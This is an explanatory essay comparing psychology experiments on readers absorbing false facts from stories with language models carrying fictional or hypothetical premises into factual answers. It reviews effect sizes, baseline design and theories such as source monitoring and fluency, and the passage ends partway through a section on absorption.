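# Is human learning from fiction a valid baseline for language models that mix up fictional and factual premises?

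## What is being compared and what a baseline must do

People learn about the world from novels, films and games, and some of what they learn is false. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make an error that looks much like this one. When given a story or a supposition to work with, a model sometimes carries an invented claim over into an answer that its user will take as fact. Psychologists have measured the human error since the early 1990s, so their figures are an obvious baseline for models, though how good a baseline depends on what one wants to measure.

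The psychologists David Rapp and Meghan Salomon describe a typical experiment in *Overcoming Misinformation* (School Administrator, 2016). Participants read stories in which characters discuss their travel plans. One character mentions that her family lives in Russia, in "the capital city St. Petersburg", and nobody in the story objects. Participants then take a surprise quiz of more than 200 general knowledge questions, including one on the capital of Russia. People who have read false lines like this get more of the related questions wrong than people who have read true ones. Ignorance explains little of this, because most people name Moscow when asked beforehand, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Current Directions*, and having just named it does not protect them.

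Suppose someone pastes the same story into a model's prompt, asks for a summary, and then asks, as a separate question, what the capital of Russia is. If the model answers "St. Petersburg", it appears to have made the same mistake as the reader. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler case in *The Intrusion Pathway*. When they put "The capital of Germany is Munich" before an unfinished sentence about Germany's capital, an open model's score for "Berlin" as the next word fell by 2.6 units on a logarithmic scale. That cuts the odds of "Berlin" about thirteenfold relative to any word whose score did not change. However, the test used a bare assertion rather than a story, and a lower score for the right word does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

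### What counts as leakage

*Fiction-to-belief leakage* occurs when a person encounters a claim only in a story and later uses it as fact. *Premise leakage* occurs when a model receives a claim only as fiction, as a hypothesis or as part of a role, and uses it in an answer meant to be factual.

The words "in an answer meant as fact" matter because the same answer can be right for one question and wrong for another. If the user wants to know what the capital is *in the story*, "St. Petersburg" is correct. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) examines models that have to report supplied data faithfully even when the data are counterfactual. The concern is that the model's own knowledge will interfere, a clash researchers call context–memory conflict. Sticking to the premise is correct in that task but is leakage in the Russian quiz, so researchers can't count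 leaks without knowing whether each answer was supposed to follow the premise or the real world.

An answer that follows a false premise but says where it came from is also hard to classify. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) placed false facts in the instructions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B. Before any special training, the model went along with the false fact in 30% of its responses, but only 8% of its responses did so without naming the prompt as the source. The lower figure is closer to a measure of premise leakage, because a response that names its source keeps the premise separate from facts about the world. Readers are harder to classify this way. In *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), participants knew they were drawing on the stories, but reading the stories also made them more inclined to think they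 had already known the "facts".

People and models also get things wrong without any help from a story. The quantity to compare is therefore the *leakage effect*:

leakage effect = error rate after a false premise − error rate on the same questions with no premise

Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, show why a baseline error rate must be subtracted. Their readers made more errors after false assertions than after true ones, but the false assertions could have done harm or the true ones could have helped. So they gave another group a story that was unrelated to the tested topics. That group erred on about 14% of the statements, against 29% after false assertions, which puts the leakage effect at 15 percentage points.

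The control group also read a story of nearly the same length. Tests of language models should do the same. In the German example, the irrelevant sentence "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 2.3, almost as much as the false claim about Munich did. Comparing answers after a story with answers to a question alone may therefore partly measure the effect of adding any text.

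*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) uses the similar term "semantic leakage" for a model's tendency to let unrelated associations from the prompt influence its text, as when it gives a character who likes yellow a job driving a school bus. This is not premise leakage, because the model does not treat a false claim from fiction as fact.

### Two routes into a model's answer

A model's lasting knowledge is stored in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Its *context window* is the text it can use while producing an answer, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and any story the user has pasted in. Processing a prompt does not change the weights, but they do change during *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen body of text.

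A premise can leak from text that the model can still read, or from training text that remains only as an effect on the weights. Experimenters who want to control the training route often use *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They generate documents that present a chosen claim as true, such as news articles, textbook passages and scripts, and train the model on them. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents for a single fact in their comparison models, whereas the reader of the travel story saw St. Petersburg mentioned once.

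Neither route exactly matches the reader's position. The reader takes the quiz without the story available, and so resembles the trained model. But the reader also read the story only once and recently (7.5 minutes of puzzles separated story and test in the experiment by Rapp and colleagues), which is closer to the position of a model with the story in its prompt.

The routes can also differ inside the model even when the answers look alike. A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that reads from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers fit it on statements whose truth they know, then apply it to new ones to distinguish a model that has absorbed a claim from one that is only following it as a premise. Sutradhar and Roger used a related tool that translates activity in the middle of the network into words, and counted how often "false", "wrong" and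 similar words appeared. When a false fact was in the prompt, these words appeared well above their usual level in the original model, but not in models fine-tuned on the fact. This evidence comes from small models and one kind of readout, but it suggests that a model can follow a premise without holding it as knowledge.

Direct questions can miss leakage too. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) compares models trained on false documents with matched models trained on truthful ones, using a card game that depends on knowing capitals. For some facts, the models answered correctly when asked directly, but their choices in the game still shifted toward the false answer. Later training on truthful corrections fixed the direct answers but not the choices in the game, so a quiz like those given to human readers would have missed the remaining effect.

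### Fiction is not a kind of misinformation

The false line about Russia and a false headline about Russia contain the same error, but a story does not present its contents as fact the way a news report does. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, define fictional information by what they call *decoupling*, which means that it is not intended to be checked against the real world and that its truth there does not matter. The definition excludes lies, fake news and honest errors because they are all presented as being about the real world. Rapp and Salovich (2018), in *Can't We Just Disregard Fake News?*, make a similar distinction between news designed to confuse, inadvertent mistakes and stories made up to entertain, but they find that exposure to inaccurate statements still affects readers' later decisions.

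The St. Petersburg line is hard to classify under this definition because it could be either invented geography or a mistake about real geography. The experimenters know that they planted it, but the reader can't tell which it is. Gander and colleagues treat a novel as layered, with each piece of information having its own status, so an invented heroine can walk through a real city. Someone reading a realistic story about a trip to Russia therefore has good reason to assume that the country is the real one. That assumption is usually reasonable, since Marsh and colleagues found that true facts in stories improved quiz answers, just as false ones made them worse. Readers do seem to adjust to the kind of story. An article in The Conversation about Rapp's work reports that false claims affect readers' knowledge much less in fantasy than in realistic fiction.

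The model experiments described above are even further from fiction. They use a bare sentence about Munich, an entry under the label "facts" in a model's instructions, and a stack of generated news articles, all of which assert something about the world. A model that accepts these claims has trusted a bad source, like a person misled by a faulty encyclopedia. Comparing its error rate with that of novel readers therefore compares two different failures. A companion article, *Taking the unreal seriously* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023), adds that training text often presents fiction as if it were fact, with no intent to deceive, so a model has to work out which it is reading from whatever cues the text provides.

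Premise leakage also covers hypothetical premises, which are not fiction either. Someone who asks what would happen if a bank failed is thinking about a possible event in this world. The reader experiments included no hypothetical premises, so a human rate from stories is not a direct baseline for a model that treats a hypothetical premise as fact.

The same distinction matters for truth probes. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about fictional cities, medicines and words as a separate class, neither true nor false, because a model may recognise them from its training text even though they make no factual claim. A probe with only two possible outputs cannot give these statements a separate label.

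### What a human baseline could be for

A baseline is a reference rate for judging whether another rate is large, small, normal or acceptable. These are different questions, and a human rate that is good enough for answering one can be useless for another.

A comparison of size, meaning whether the model makes the error more often than people do, requires matched conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against human abilities, calls for the same tasks, instructions, response format and access to tools on both sides, and for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to say how many people took the human test, how they were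 recruited and how their test differed from the model's. The experiment that found the 15-point effect used two groups of 28 undergraduates from one university, which is adequate for showing that an effect exists but a weak basis for estimating what people in general do.

The choice of claims and stories matters at least as much as the choice of readers. Readers may accept St. Petersburg as Russia's capital but are unlikely to accept Brasilia, so any human rate applies only to particular claims in particular stories. A fair comparison of effect sizes must use the same claims and scoring for people and models, and include a control without the premise for each. Scoring matters because models often grade other models' answers, and in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, changing the grader made the measured effect of counterfactual data three to four times larger.

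Using people to explain a model's errors requires evidence that both fail for the same reason, which equal error rates do not provide. If a reader and a model each miss 30 questions out of 100 for unrelated reasons, they will still share about nine misses by chance. Geirhos (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of whether two systems err on the same items more often than their accuracy alone would predict, and applied it to people and image-recognition networks. The overlap was barely above chance, which suggests very different strategies. A study of leakage would therefore test whether the same claims mislead both readers and the model, and whether a change that protects readers, such as moving the story into a fantasy world, also protects the model. The framework of Burnell and colleagues deliberately leaves out how a system does a task and measures only what it can do. A human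 baseline that met all their conditions could therefore show how the effect in models compares in size with the effect in people without showing whether the cause is the same. Conversely, one mechanism might produce a small effect in people and a large one in models, and a study could still detect it from the pattern of errors despite badly matched rates.

A baseline can also be used as a standard, as when someone argues that a model's error rate is acceptable because people do no better. This argument needs a premise about what users are entitled to expect, which no experiment on readers provides. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue that AI systems should meet different standards of truthfulness from people, and in some respects higher ones. They reason that the usual ways of holding speakers to account are hard to apply to machines, and that strict standards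 would probably be easier to meet and monitor for AI. They also warn that political interests could capture whatever body decides what is true. That objection is serious where the facts are disputed, but it has little force against a rule that a model should name the capital of Russia correctly.

The best argument for a human standard is that if a model takes over work that a person used to do and makes fewer mistakes, its users are better off. That argument supports comparing the model with someone who did that work, such as a librarian at an enquiry desk with reference books to hand, rather than with a student reading a story for course credit. Developers do not present the ordinary reader as the target either. Anthropic, for example, writes of the "high standards of honesty" it wants its Claude models to hold. The test that Evans and colleagues propose is whether contemporary AI systems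 should have been able to recognise a statement as unacceptably likely to be false, regardless of how humans perform. A model that answers "Moscow" when asked without a story and "St. Petersburg" after reading one would probably fail this test, however many readers make the same mistake.

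## How much people take from stories in controlled experiments

The 15-point leakage effect that Rapp and colleagues measured is one result from more than thirty years of research. Other experiments found effects from about 9 points to more than 40. Much of that spread comes from how experimenters choose the facts and score the answers, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing each experiment's design.

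### The standard design

Most of these experiments resemble the one that Marsh and colleagues published in 2003. The experimenters start from published norms, which record how many people can answer each of several hundred general knowledge questions. They pick some of the facts and write short stories that mention them in passing. Fazio (2018), a psychologist who has run many of these studies, describes a story about a summer job at a planetarium, where the narrator has to go through the basics of astronomy, including that Saturn is the largest planet. (It is Jupiter.)

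Each fact has three versions. In the true version, a character mentions wanting to cross the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. The false but plausible version names the Atlantic instead, and the neutral version mentions the world's largest ocean without naming it. Every reader gets some facts in each version, and the experimenters rotate the versions across readers so that an unusually hard question can't distort the comparison.

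After reading, participants spend a few minutes on an unrelated task, such as putting strings of digits in order, so that the story is no longer fresh in their minds. They then take a general knowledge test that mixes questions about the planted facts with questions on other subjects. Usually, they write their own answers, and the experimenters ask them to leave a question blank rather than guess.

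Marsh and colleagues found that false versions of the stories led readers to give false answers about well-known facts as well as obscure ones, and that reading the stories repeatedly made the effect larger. Houghton, Poirier and Klin (2022), in *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*, used 24 facts from that study with 72 undergraduates. The story's error appeared in 36.5% of responses after the false version and 4.6% after the neutral version. By this count, the leakage effect is about 32 percentage points.

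Correct answers fell much less, from 30.6% after the neutral version to 21.2% after the false one. In net terms, only about 9 points of the 32-point rise in false answers replaced correct answers, and the rest replaced blanks and other mistakes. Most of these readers had learned a false answer to a question they could not otherwise have answered, which is a different failure from giving up something they knew. If every response except the correct one counts as an error, the leakage effect is 9 points.

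The choice of control matters just as much. Readers who saw the true version answered 51.4% of the questions correctly, because the story had taught some of them the answer. Comparing the false version with the true one instead of the neutral one would show a loss of 30 points in correct answers, mostly because the true statements had helped readers.

Readers can also pick up errors that a story only implies. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, wrote stories in which two separate references to the real world together implied a third claim. On a later test, readers gave the implied answer whether it was true or false, and it made no difference whether the two references were adjacent or many sentences apart. A test that covers only errors stated outright will therefore miss some of what readers take from a story.

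### A worked example with well-known claims

Rapp and colleagues used broader claims, such as that seat belts save lives or that mental illness is not contagious. They adapted a 19-page story called "The Kidnapping", in which people at an American college talk to each other over one day. Sixteen of their conversations contained a test claim. Each reader saw eight of the claims in true form and eight in false form. The characters often gave reasons for their claims. For example, one who doubts the value of seat belts points out that a belt can trap someone who needs to get out of a car.

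The researchers tried to choose claims that readers would recognize as true or false. They showed both forms of each claim to a separate group of students, asked which was more accurate, and replaced three claims on which agreement was too low. A second group of 30 students then chose the right form 92% of the time on average, but only 68% of the time for the weakest claim, so not everyone knew all of the "well known" claims.

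In the main experiment, students read the story at their own pace and, after the puzzles, judged statements as true or false. Sixteen statements summarised the claims, and another sixteen were urban legends, such as how many spiders a person swallows in a year. The experimenters told students to answer by what is true in everyday life, so they had no good reason to answer by what was true in the story.

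After reading false assertions, students got 29.39% of judgements wrong, compared with 14.45% in the control group, which read a detective story. The difference is 14.94 points, which rounds to the 15-point effect. After true assertions, 14.52% of judgements were wrong, so the true assertions made no measurable difference, presumably because the students already knew most of them. The true version can therefore stand in for a neutral control in this experiment, but not in the one by Houghton and colleagues.

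The test statistic for the comparison between the two groups implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 23 points for the figure. This interval accounts for chance in which students took part, but not in which claims the researchers chose. Individual readers also varied widely, partly because each judged only a handful of statements of each kind.

The characters' arguments may account for some of the effect. In a later experiment, the researchers removed the sentences that supported the claims, which shortened the story by about 1,500 words, and reworded the test statements so that they were more clearly true or false. The 32 students who simply read this version misjudged 19.53% of the test statements after reading false assertions and 9.38% after reading true ones, a gap of 10 points. Because both the story and the test changed, the experiment can't show how much of the drop from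 15 points to 10 was due to the missing arguments.

### Asking readers to look for errors

The largest reductions come from giving readers a task. Rapp and colleagues asked 28 other students to correct, in pencil, anything inaccurate in the original story. These students got 18.49% of the statements wrong after reading false assertions and 14.05% after reading true ones. That gap is about 4.4 points, compared with almost 15 for ordinary readers.

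The students corrected only about half of the false assertions. Their later judgments were wrong 10.69% of the time for assertions they had corrected and 26.42% of the time for those they had missed (23 readers provided data on both). The second rate is close to that of people who had simply read the story, so asking students to check facts seems to have helped them little with the errors they missed.

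We can't credit the whole difference to editing, because the readers chose what to edit and were probably best at spotting false claims on subjects they knew well. They would have done better on those statements even without editing. The experiment with the shortened story gives stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 96 students to read the story, correct it or highlight its errors. After false assertions, the correctors got 8.59% wrong and the highlighters 12.5%, compared with 19.53% for the readers. The correctors took about four and a half minutes longer than the readers, but the benefit of checking remained when the researchers controlled for time.

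Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, warned students that the stories might contain errors, but the warning did not reduce how much the students relied on them. Simplifying the prose to an American sixth-grade level did not help either, though it should have left readers with more attention to spare. Having readers press a key whenever they detected an error did help. Even then, according to Fazio, readers who checked each sentence caught about 30% of the errors, when their knowledge should have allowed them to catch at least 70%. They also repeated about 5% of the errors they had caught, according to Dreyer (2013) in *Research Bulletin*.

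Two other measures intended to reduce these errors increased them. Fazio and her colleagues played the stories as slowed-down recordings, expecting listeners to use the extra time to notice mistakes, but the listeners gave more of the false answers afterwards. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) printed the critical information in red and asked readers to pay particular attention to it. The readers did so, and repeated the errors more often.

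Asking readers to reflect on their own susceptibility to inaccurate information may work better than the usual warning that a story may contain mistakes. Houghton and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Nikita Salovich and David Rapp in which readers did this before reading, and the errors in the stories then influenced them less. The results may differ because the exercise is about the reader rather than the text.

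Telling people the right answer seems more reliable than asking them to be vigilant. In *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, students studied texts and watched films that each contradicted a text on one point. Telling students to watch for inaccuracies did not reduce the number of film errors they absorbed, and they sometimes repeated errors they had correctly identified. Giving them feedback about the inaccuracies substantially reduced the number of errors.

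Any human baseline therefore has to specify the reader's task. For the shortened story, the error rate after false assertions was more than twice as high among students who just read as among students at the same university who were correcting the text.

### Knowledge and plausibility

Readers can pick up false claims from stories even when they had known the facts. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked participants general knowledge questions two weeks before they read the stories, to see whether a false statement such as "Franklin invented the light bulb" contradicted something each person had known. Participants were just as likely to pick up errors that contradicted their earlier knowledge as errors that did not.

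This is probably the most important result for a comparison with language models, which usually know the facts in question too. However, one correct answer two weeks earlier is only weak evidence that a person knew the fact firmly. It shows that they could produce the fact that day, but they may have been unsure of some of the facts counted as "known".

Knowledge protects readers against errors that are far enough from the truth. Fazio notes that people who read that Pluto is the largest planet do not come to believe it, although many accept Saturn. Marsh and Yang (2017), in their review of research on false beliefs, *Believing Things That Are Not True*, likewise conclude that people tolerate errors less as the errors become more blatant. Houts (2021), in the master's thesis *Facts from Fiction*, used modified versions of the 2003 stories to compare "small lies" with "big lies". For the largest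 ocean, the small lie was the Atlantic and the big lie was the Red Sea. False statements again made readers less accurate, and readers were more likely to give small lies than big ones as answers on the test.

Researchers studying the effect have good reason to choose errors that people will believe. The published rates reflect that choice, so they are not estimates of how often people believe false statements in novels in general.

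What people want to be true may also matter, although the recent evidence comes from outside fiction. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, treat the 2013 result on prior knowledge as established, but their own experiments used single claims about scientific controversies rather than stories. Participants made more errors on false claims that agreed with their beliefs. People rarely hold such beliefs about trivia on oceans and planets, so a rate measured with trivia may be a poor guide to the rate for stories about politics or medicine.

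### Who is telling the story

Houghton and colleagues tested whether readers discount errors from an unreliable narrator. In their first experiment, reliable narrators had excellent memories and worked hard, while unreliable ones were forgetful and irresponsible. Readers repeated 40.6% of the false statements by reliable narrators and 32.3% of those by unreliable ones. The difference was 13.9 points in a story about a medical student but only 2.8 points in the other, about a sea voyage.

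The researchers suspected that the medical story had made the narrator seem expert or incompetent, whereas the sea story had only made her seem likeable or odd. They therefore wrote a new story about a narrator called Wanda and made her expertise, or lack of it, obvious. A full page introduced her, and she commented repeatedly on her good or bad memory throughout the story. This time readers repeated 53.4% of the errors from the credible Wanda and 39.4% of those from the less credible one. They also gave more correct answers after reading an error from the less credible Wanda (25.1% against 13.2%).

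A third experiment with 105 students used the same story but showed it one line at a time on a screen and asked for quick true-or-false judgements. Students accepted 70.9% of the false statements they had read from the credible narrator and 57.6% of those from the less credible one. The difference was 13 or 14 points on both kinds of test. But when readers had to write their own answers, the narrator who gave clear signs of a bad memory still misled them about four times in ten.

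In Houts's stories, the narrator made two absurd claims before the critical fact, for example that the Pilgrims came to America on the Titanic, but nobody described the narrator as unreliable. Readers then used true statements that followed less, while their handling of false ones did not change significantly. In the experiments by Houghton and colleagues, by contrast, credibility affected how readers handled false statements but not true ones.

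Readers may respond more to an explicit description of a narrator than to a couple of silly mistakes, which they have to notice first. The 14-point reduction is therefore best seen as the effect of making the narrator's failings very obvious, which few novels do so insistently.

### What happens over time

Nearly all the rates so far come from tests people took within minutes of reading. The two main findings on longer delays differ. Marsh and colleagues tested some readers again after a week and found that the stories had the strongest effects on questions repeated from the first test. That makes the later rate hard to interpret, because a reader who answered "Saturn" on the first test had practised the error as well as read it.

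Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found in a 2007 study, summarised by Houghton and colleagues, that false statements in a fictional narrative became more persuasive after two weeks. They measured how far readers accepted a claim, whereas Marsh and colleagues asked readers to produce a specific answer. Both results can be right, since someone may grow more inclined to agree with a general claim while forgetting a particular name. A baseline therefore depends heavily on whether researchers measure agreement or recall, and on when they measure it.

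### Is there a single human rate?

The finding that people take information from stories is well established, and researchers have replicated it with different stories and kinds of test. The size of the effect depends heavily on the experiment, so there is no single human rate. The table compares results from two research groups.

| Experiment | Response counted | After false claim | Comparison | Difference in points |
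|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapp and colleagues, full story | Wrong true/false judgement | 29.4% | 14.5% (unrelated story) | 15 |
| Rapp and colleagues, shortened story | Wrong true/false judgement | 19.5% | 9.4% (true version) | 10 |
| Houghton and colleagues, first experiment | Anything but the right answer | 78.8% | 69.4% (neutral version) | 9 |
| Houghton and colleagues, first experiment | The story's false answer | 36.5% | 4.6% (neutral version) | 32 |
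| Houghton and colleagues, second experiment | The story's false answer | 46.4% | 2.2% (true version) | 44 |
| Houghton and colleagues, third experiment | False statement judged true | 64.3% | 41.9% (other false statements) | 22 |

Only the comparisons with an unrelated story or a neutral version fit the definition of the leakage effect, and they range from 9 to 32 points. The lowest and highest figures come from the same students answering the same questions, and differ only because one counts the story's false answers and the other counts the missing correct answers.

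The test format also affects the figures. Someone who doesn't know the answer will still be right about half the time on a true-or-false question, but will usually leave an open question blank. People also tend to answer "true". In the third experiment by Houghton and colleagues, students accepted 42% of false statements that had not appeared in the story, so most of the raw acceptance rate of 64% would probably have been there without the story. Anyone converting these figures into a rate for models has to account for this first.

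Almost all of the figures above also come from undergraduates, and a student who reads a story in a laboratory has less reason to care about it than someone who chose the book. In a 2005 study, Marsh and colleagues gave stories to younger adults, healthy older adults and people with early Alzheimer-type dementia, and found that the errors in the stories misled healthy older adults too. The effect is therefore unlikely to be limited to students, but the study does not give a rate for the general population.

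The 15-point figure from Rapp and colleagues is the closest available to a suitable baseline, because the study used claims that most students knew were false and had a separate group read a story without them. But the figure applies to students who read a realistic story for no particular purpose, read plausible arguments for the false claims and took a true-or-false test a few minutes later. For those conditions, the data are compatible with anything between about 7 and 23 points.

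## Why people take false claims from stories

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why a reader might answer "the Atlantic" on a quiz about the largest ocean after reading a story that says so. She may have believed the claim as she read it, or been too caught up in the story to check it. She may have remembered the claim but forgotten that the story was her only source. Or the answer may have come to mind so easily that she thought she had always known it. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about who makes the error and when.

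### Losing track of the source

One explanation involves *source monitoring*, the processes by which a person works out where a memory came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the general framework and lists the "incorporation of fiction into fact" among the errors it covers. An encyclopedia entry with the same title gives the example of a person deciding whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. Sometimes the judgement is quick and automatic, as when a person recalls a fact in a teacher's voice and assumes the teacher said it, but at other times people have to reason it out.

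On this account, a reader remembers the claim about the Atlantic but forgets that a fictional character made it, so she assumes she learned it at school. If so, people with poor memory for sources should repeat the most false claims from stories. People who know that an answer came from the story should also be able to avoid giving it as fact.

Errors in remembering sources can't explain why older children take more false claims from stories than younger children do. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) had early school-aged children listen to stories that contained correct and incorrect facts, then gave them a general knowledge test. Hearing correct facts helped children of all ages, but only the older children gave the stories' false answers, even though they were better at remembering sources.

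Fazio and Marsh offer a simpler explanation. A child must form a new memory of a false fact to repeat it, and older children are better at forming new memories. A correct fact, however, can help a child by activating something she already half knows. The pattern isn't limited to fiction. In *The malleability of developmental trends in neutral and negative* (2016), children and adults watched a video and then received misinformation about related details that the video had not shown. Adults and children aged 11 and 12 accepted more of the misinformation than children aged 6 and 7.

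Source errors could still matter despite these results. Older and younger children differ in many ways, and among children who remember a false fact equally well, those who forget where they heard it might be more likely to repeat it. Testing that would require changing how well people remember the source without changing how well they remember the claim, for instance by reading some of the claims aloud in a distinctive voice.

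Ageing provides a second test, because older adults tend to have trouble remembering sources. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) suggest that ageing may affect memory for sources more than other kinds of memory. If so, older adults should take more errors from stories than younger adults do, but Marsh and colleagues (2005) found that they take fewer. Stories affected people with very mild or mild Alzheimer-type dementia even less, and affected them most when they were reminded that the stories might contain the answers.

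Marsh and colleagues concluded that the harm from false facts depends more on episodic memory (memory for particular occasions), while the benefit from true facts depends on activating existing knowledge. Both age studies therefore indicate that a good memory can make a person more vulnerable to false facts. The evidence from older adults is a little weaker, because they may have already known more of the right answers.

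The second prediction, about people who remember the source, also fails. Participants in the 2003 study by Marsh and colleagues knew they were using the stories but still came to believe they had already known the "facts". They believed this even about false answers that people rarely gave without reading the story, so most of these participants can't have known those answers beforehand.

Readers who credit a claim to earlier learning that probably never happened are still mistaken about its source. But the simple explanation describes a different mistake, and reminding these readers of the story would not correct theirs.

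Forgetting the source may matter more as time passes. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found that a fictional narrative became more persuasive over two weeks, as one would expect if readers remembered the claim but forgot that it came from a story. Most of the experiments, however, test people within minutes of reading, when few can have forgotten the source.

### Believing a claim in order to understand it

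A second explanation is that the error happens during reading. Descartes held that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it, whereas Spinoza held that understanding a claim involves believing it and that rejecting it is a separate, later step. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) tested this by showing people true and false statements and sometimes interrupting them as they processed the information. If Spinoza was right, an interruption should leave people believing false statements without making them doubt true ones, and the results fitted his model.

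Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested whether believing false statements affects decisions. Participants read crime reports in which some statements were labeled false, then recommended prison sentences. As they read, digits crawled across the screen, and some participants had to search them for the number 5. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, those searching for 5s recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse, compared with 6.03 and 7.03 years for participants who could ignore the digits.

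Like the label in these reports, the word "novel" on a cover tells readers not to take the contents as fact. Yet readers picked up just as many false claims when the prose was simpler, and more when recordings were slower. The effort of rejecting false claims therefore doesn't seem to explain the errors, since an easier text or more time should have reduced them. *Learning errors from fiction* concludes that readers don't spontaneously check fiction for accuracy but can do so when reminded at each item.

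The evidence for Spinoza's view also has a problem. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out that most of it comes from experiments with invented facts, such as facts about an imaginary animal called a "glark". Participants had no knowledge to check these statements against, but people reading about a real subject, such as oceans, usually have some.

When readers have relevant knowledge, they seem to use it without trying. Wertgen and Richter (2020), in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, review experiments in which people read a true or false sentence while doing an unrelated task, such as judging the colour of a word. Whether the sentence is true affects how they do the task. People also read more slowly when a sentence conflicts with what they know. This happens even with errors they don't consciously notice, as when a question about the animals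 on the ark names Moses instead of Noah.

Wertgen and Richter put false claims like "The Atlantic is the biggest ocean in the world" into short stories, where either an expert or a non-expert made them. Readers slowed down more when the expert made the false claim, and they rated it as less plausible. In experiments by Houghton and colleagues, however, readers later repeated more errors from credible narrators than from unreliable ones. The stories differed, and Wertgen and Richter measured reactions during and just after reading rather than later knowledge. Still, together the results suggest that readers can register that something is wrong with a claim and use it anyway.

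Wertgen and Richter describe a model of comprehension by the psychologists Edward O'Brien and Anne Cook that suggests how this might happen. Words in the text first activate related knowledge. The reader then connects that knowledge with the text, and finally evaluates how well the two fit. These stages overlap, and the reader moves on once the fit is good enough, sometimes while still evaluating the last sentence. The claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean may fit well enough for the reader to continue after a slight hesitation, because the Atlantic is very large. "Pluto is the largest planet" would not, which is consistent with the finding that readers resist blatant errors.

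Spinoza's view is therefore too strong as an explanation of story errors, since readers do evaluate familiar claims as they read. The evidence better fits a weaker version, in which people treat a claim as true unless they have enough reason to doubt it. How much reason they need can change. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) reports a study of 122 children aged four to seven. Those who had heard statements they could tell were false gathered more evidence before judging a claim on a new subject, and the more false statements they had heard, the more they checked.

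Warnings had no such effect on students reading stories, possibly because catching a speaker in an error is more persuasive than hearing that errors may occur. An experiment could test this by putting a few obvious mistakes at the start of a story. Houts ran a similar test with her narrator's absurd claims. They did not significantly change how readers handled later false statements, so the children's result may not carry over to adults reading fiction.

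### Mistaking ease of recall for knowledge

People judge whether a statement is true partly by how easily they can process or recall it, which psychologists call *fluency*. Repetition makes a statement more fluent, so people are more likely to believe statements they have met before. This is usually sensible. Fazio explains in Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020) that statements people hear many times are more likely to be true than new ones, and that children already rely on repetition by age five.

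In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Brashier, Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements, such as the one about the Atlantic, seem truer even to people who knew better. After the experiment, they checked what each participant knew. A statistical model of the answers indicated that participants sometimes relied on fluency even when they had the relevant knowledge, which the researchers call *knowledge neglect*.

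A story could have the same effect. It leaves "the Atlantic" fresh in memory, so the answer comes to mind quickly during the quiz, and the reader takes that speed as a sign that she knows it. This would explain why readers claim to have known false answers all along, and why Fazio and colleagues found that giving readers the right answer two weeks before the story did not protect them from the false one.

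This account would also explain several odd results. People gave more of a story's errors as answers when they had read it repeatedly, heard it slowly or seen the errors in red, even though each change gave them a better chance to notice the errors. These changes would produce more wrong answers if they mainly strengthened people's memory of the false claims.

Rapp and colleagues describe how a new memory can compete with old knowledge. A reader may know that the capital of Kentucky is Frankfort. If she then reads that it is Louisville, which is probably more familiar to her, she forms a new link between Kentucky and Louisville. A later question about the capital can bring back both the link and the occasion when she formed it, and Louisville may keep her from recalling Frankfort.

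On this view, the best protection is to think of the right answer while reading the wrong one. The experiment with the shortened version of "The Kidnapping" fits that idea. Students who had corrected or highlighted a false claim later misjudged it 2% to 4% of the time, compared with 23% to 27% for false claims they had missed. Rapp and colleagues suggest that the correction may become part of the memory of the story, or that recalling the right answer once may make it easier to recall again. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Students also presumably marked the claims they knew most about, so prior knowledge may account for some of the difference.

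Fluency alone doesn't explain why people take false claims from stories. If five-year-olds already treat repetition as a sign of truth, we might expect the younger children in Fazio and Marsh's experiment to have made story errors, but they didn't. The tests may explain the difference. A child who judges a repeated statement hears it again and only has to find it familiar, while a child who answers a quiz question has to recall the false answer.

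If people repeat errors from a story because the errors are easy to recall, they should give them quickly and feel sure of them. A direct test would compare the speed and confidence of these answers with those of answers people knew before reading the story. Making the right answer equally easy to recall should also reduce these errors, for example by having readers see it in an unrelated text between the story and the quiz.

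### Absorption and reading for pleasure

An intuitive explanation is that stories mislead people because they are absorbing. Researchers call this absorption *transportation* and measure it with questionnaires about attention, mental imagery and feeling for the characters. Transported readers may have less access to what they know about the real world, and so miss errors they would otherwise catch. If this is right, people should take more false claims from more engaging texts.

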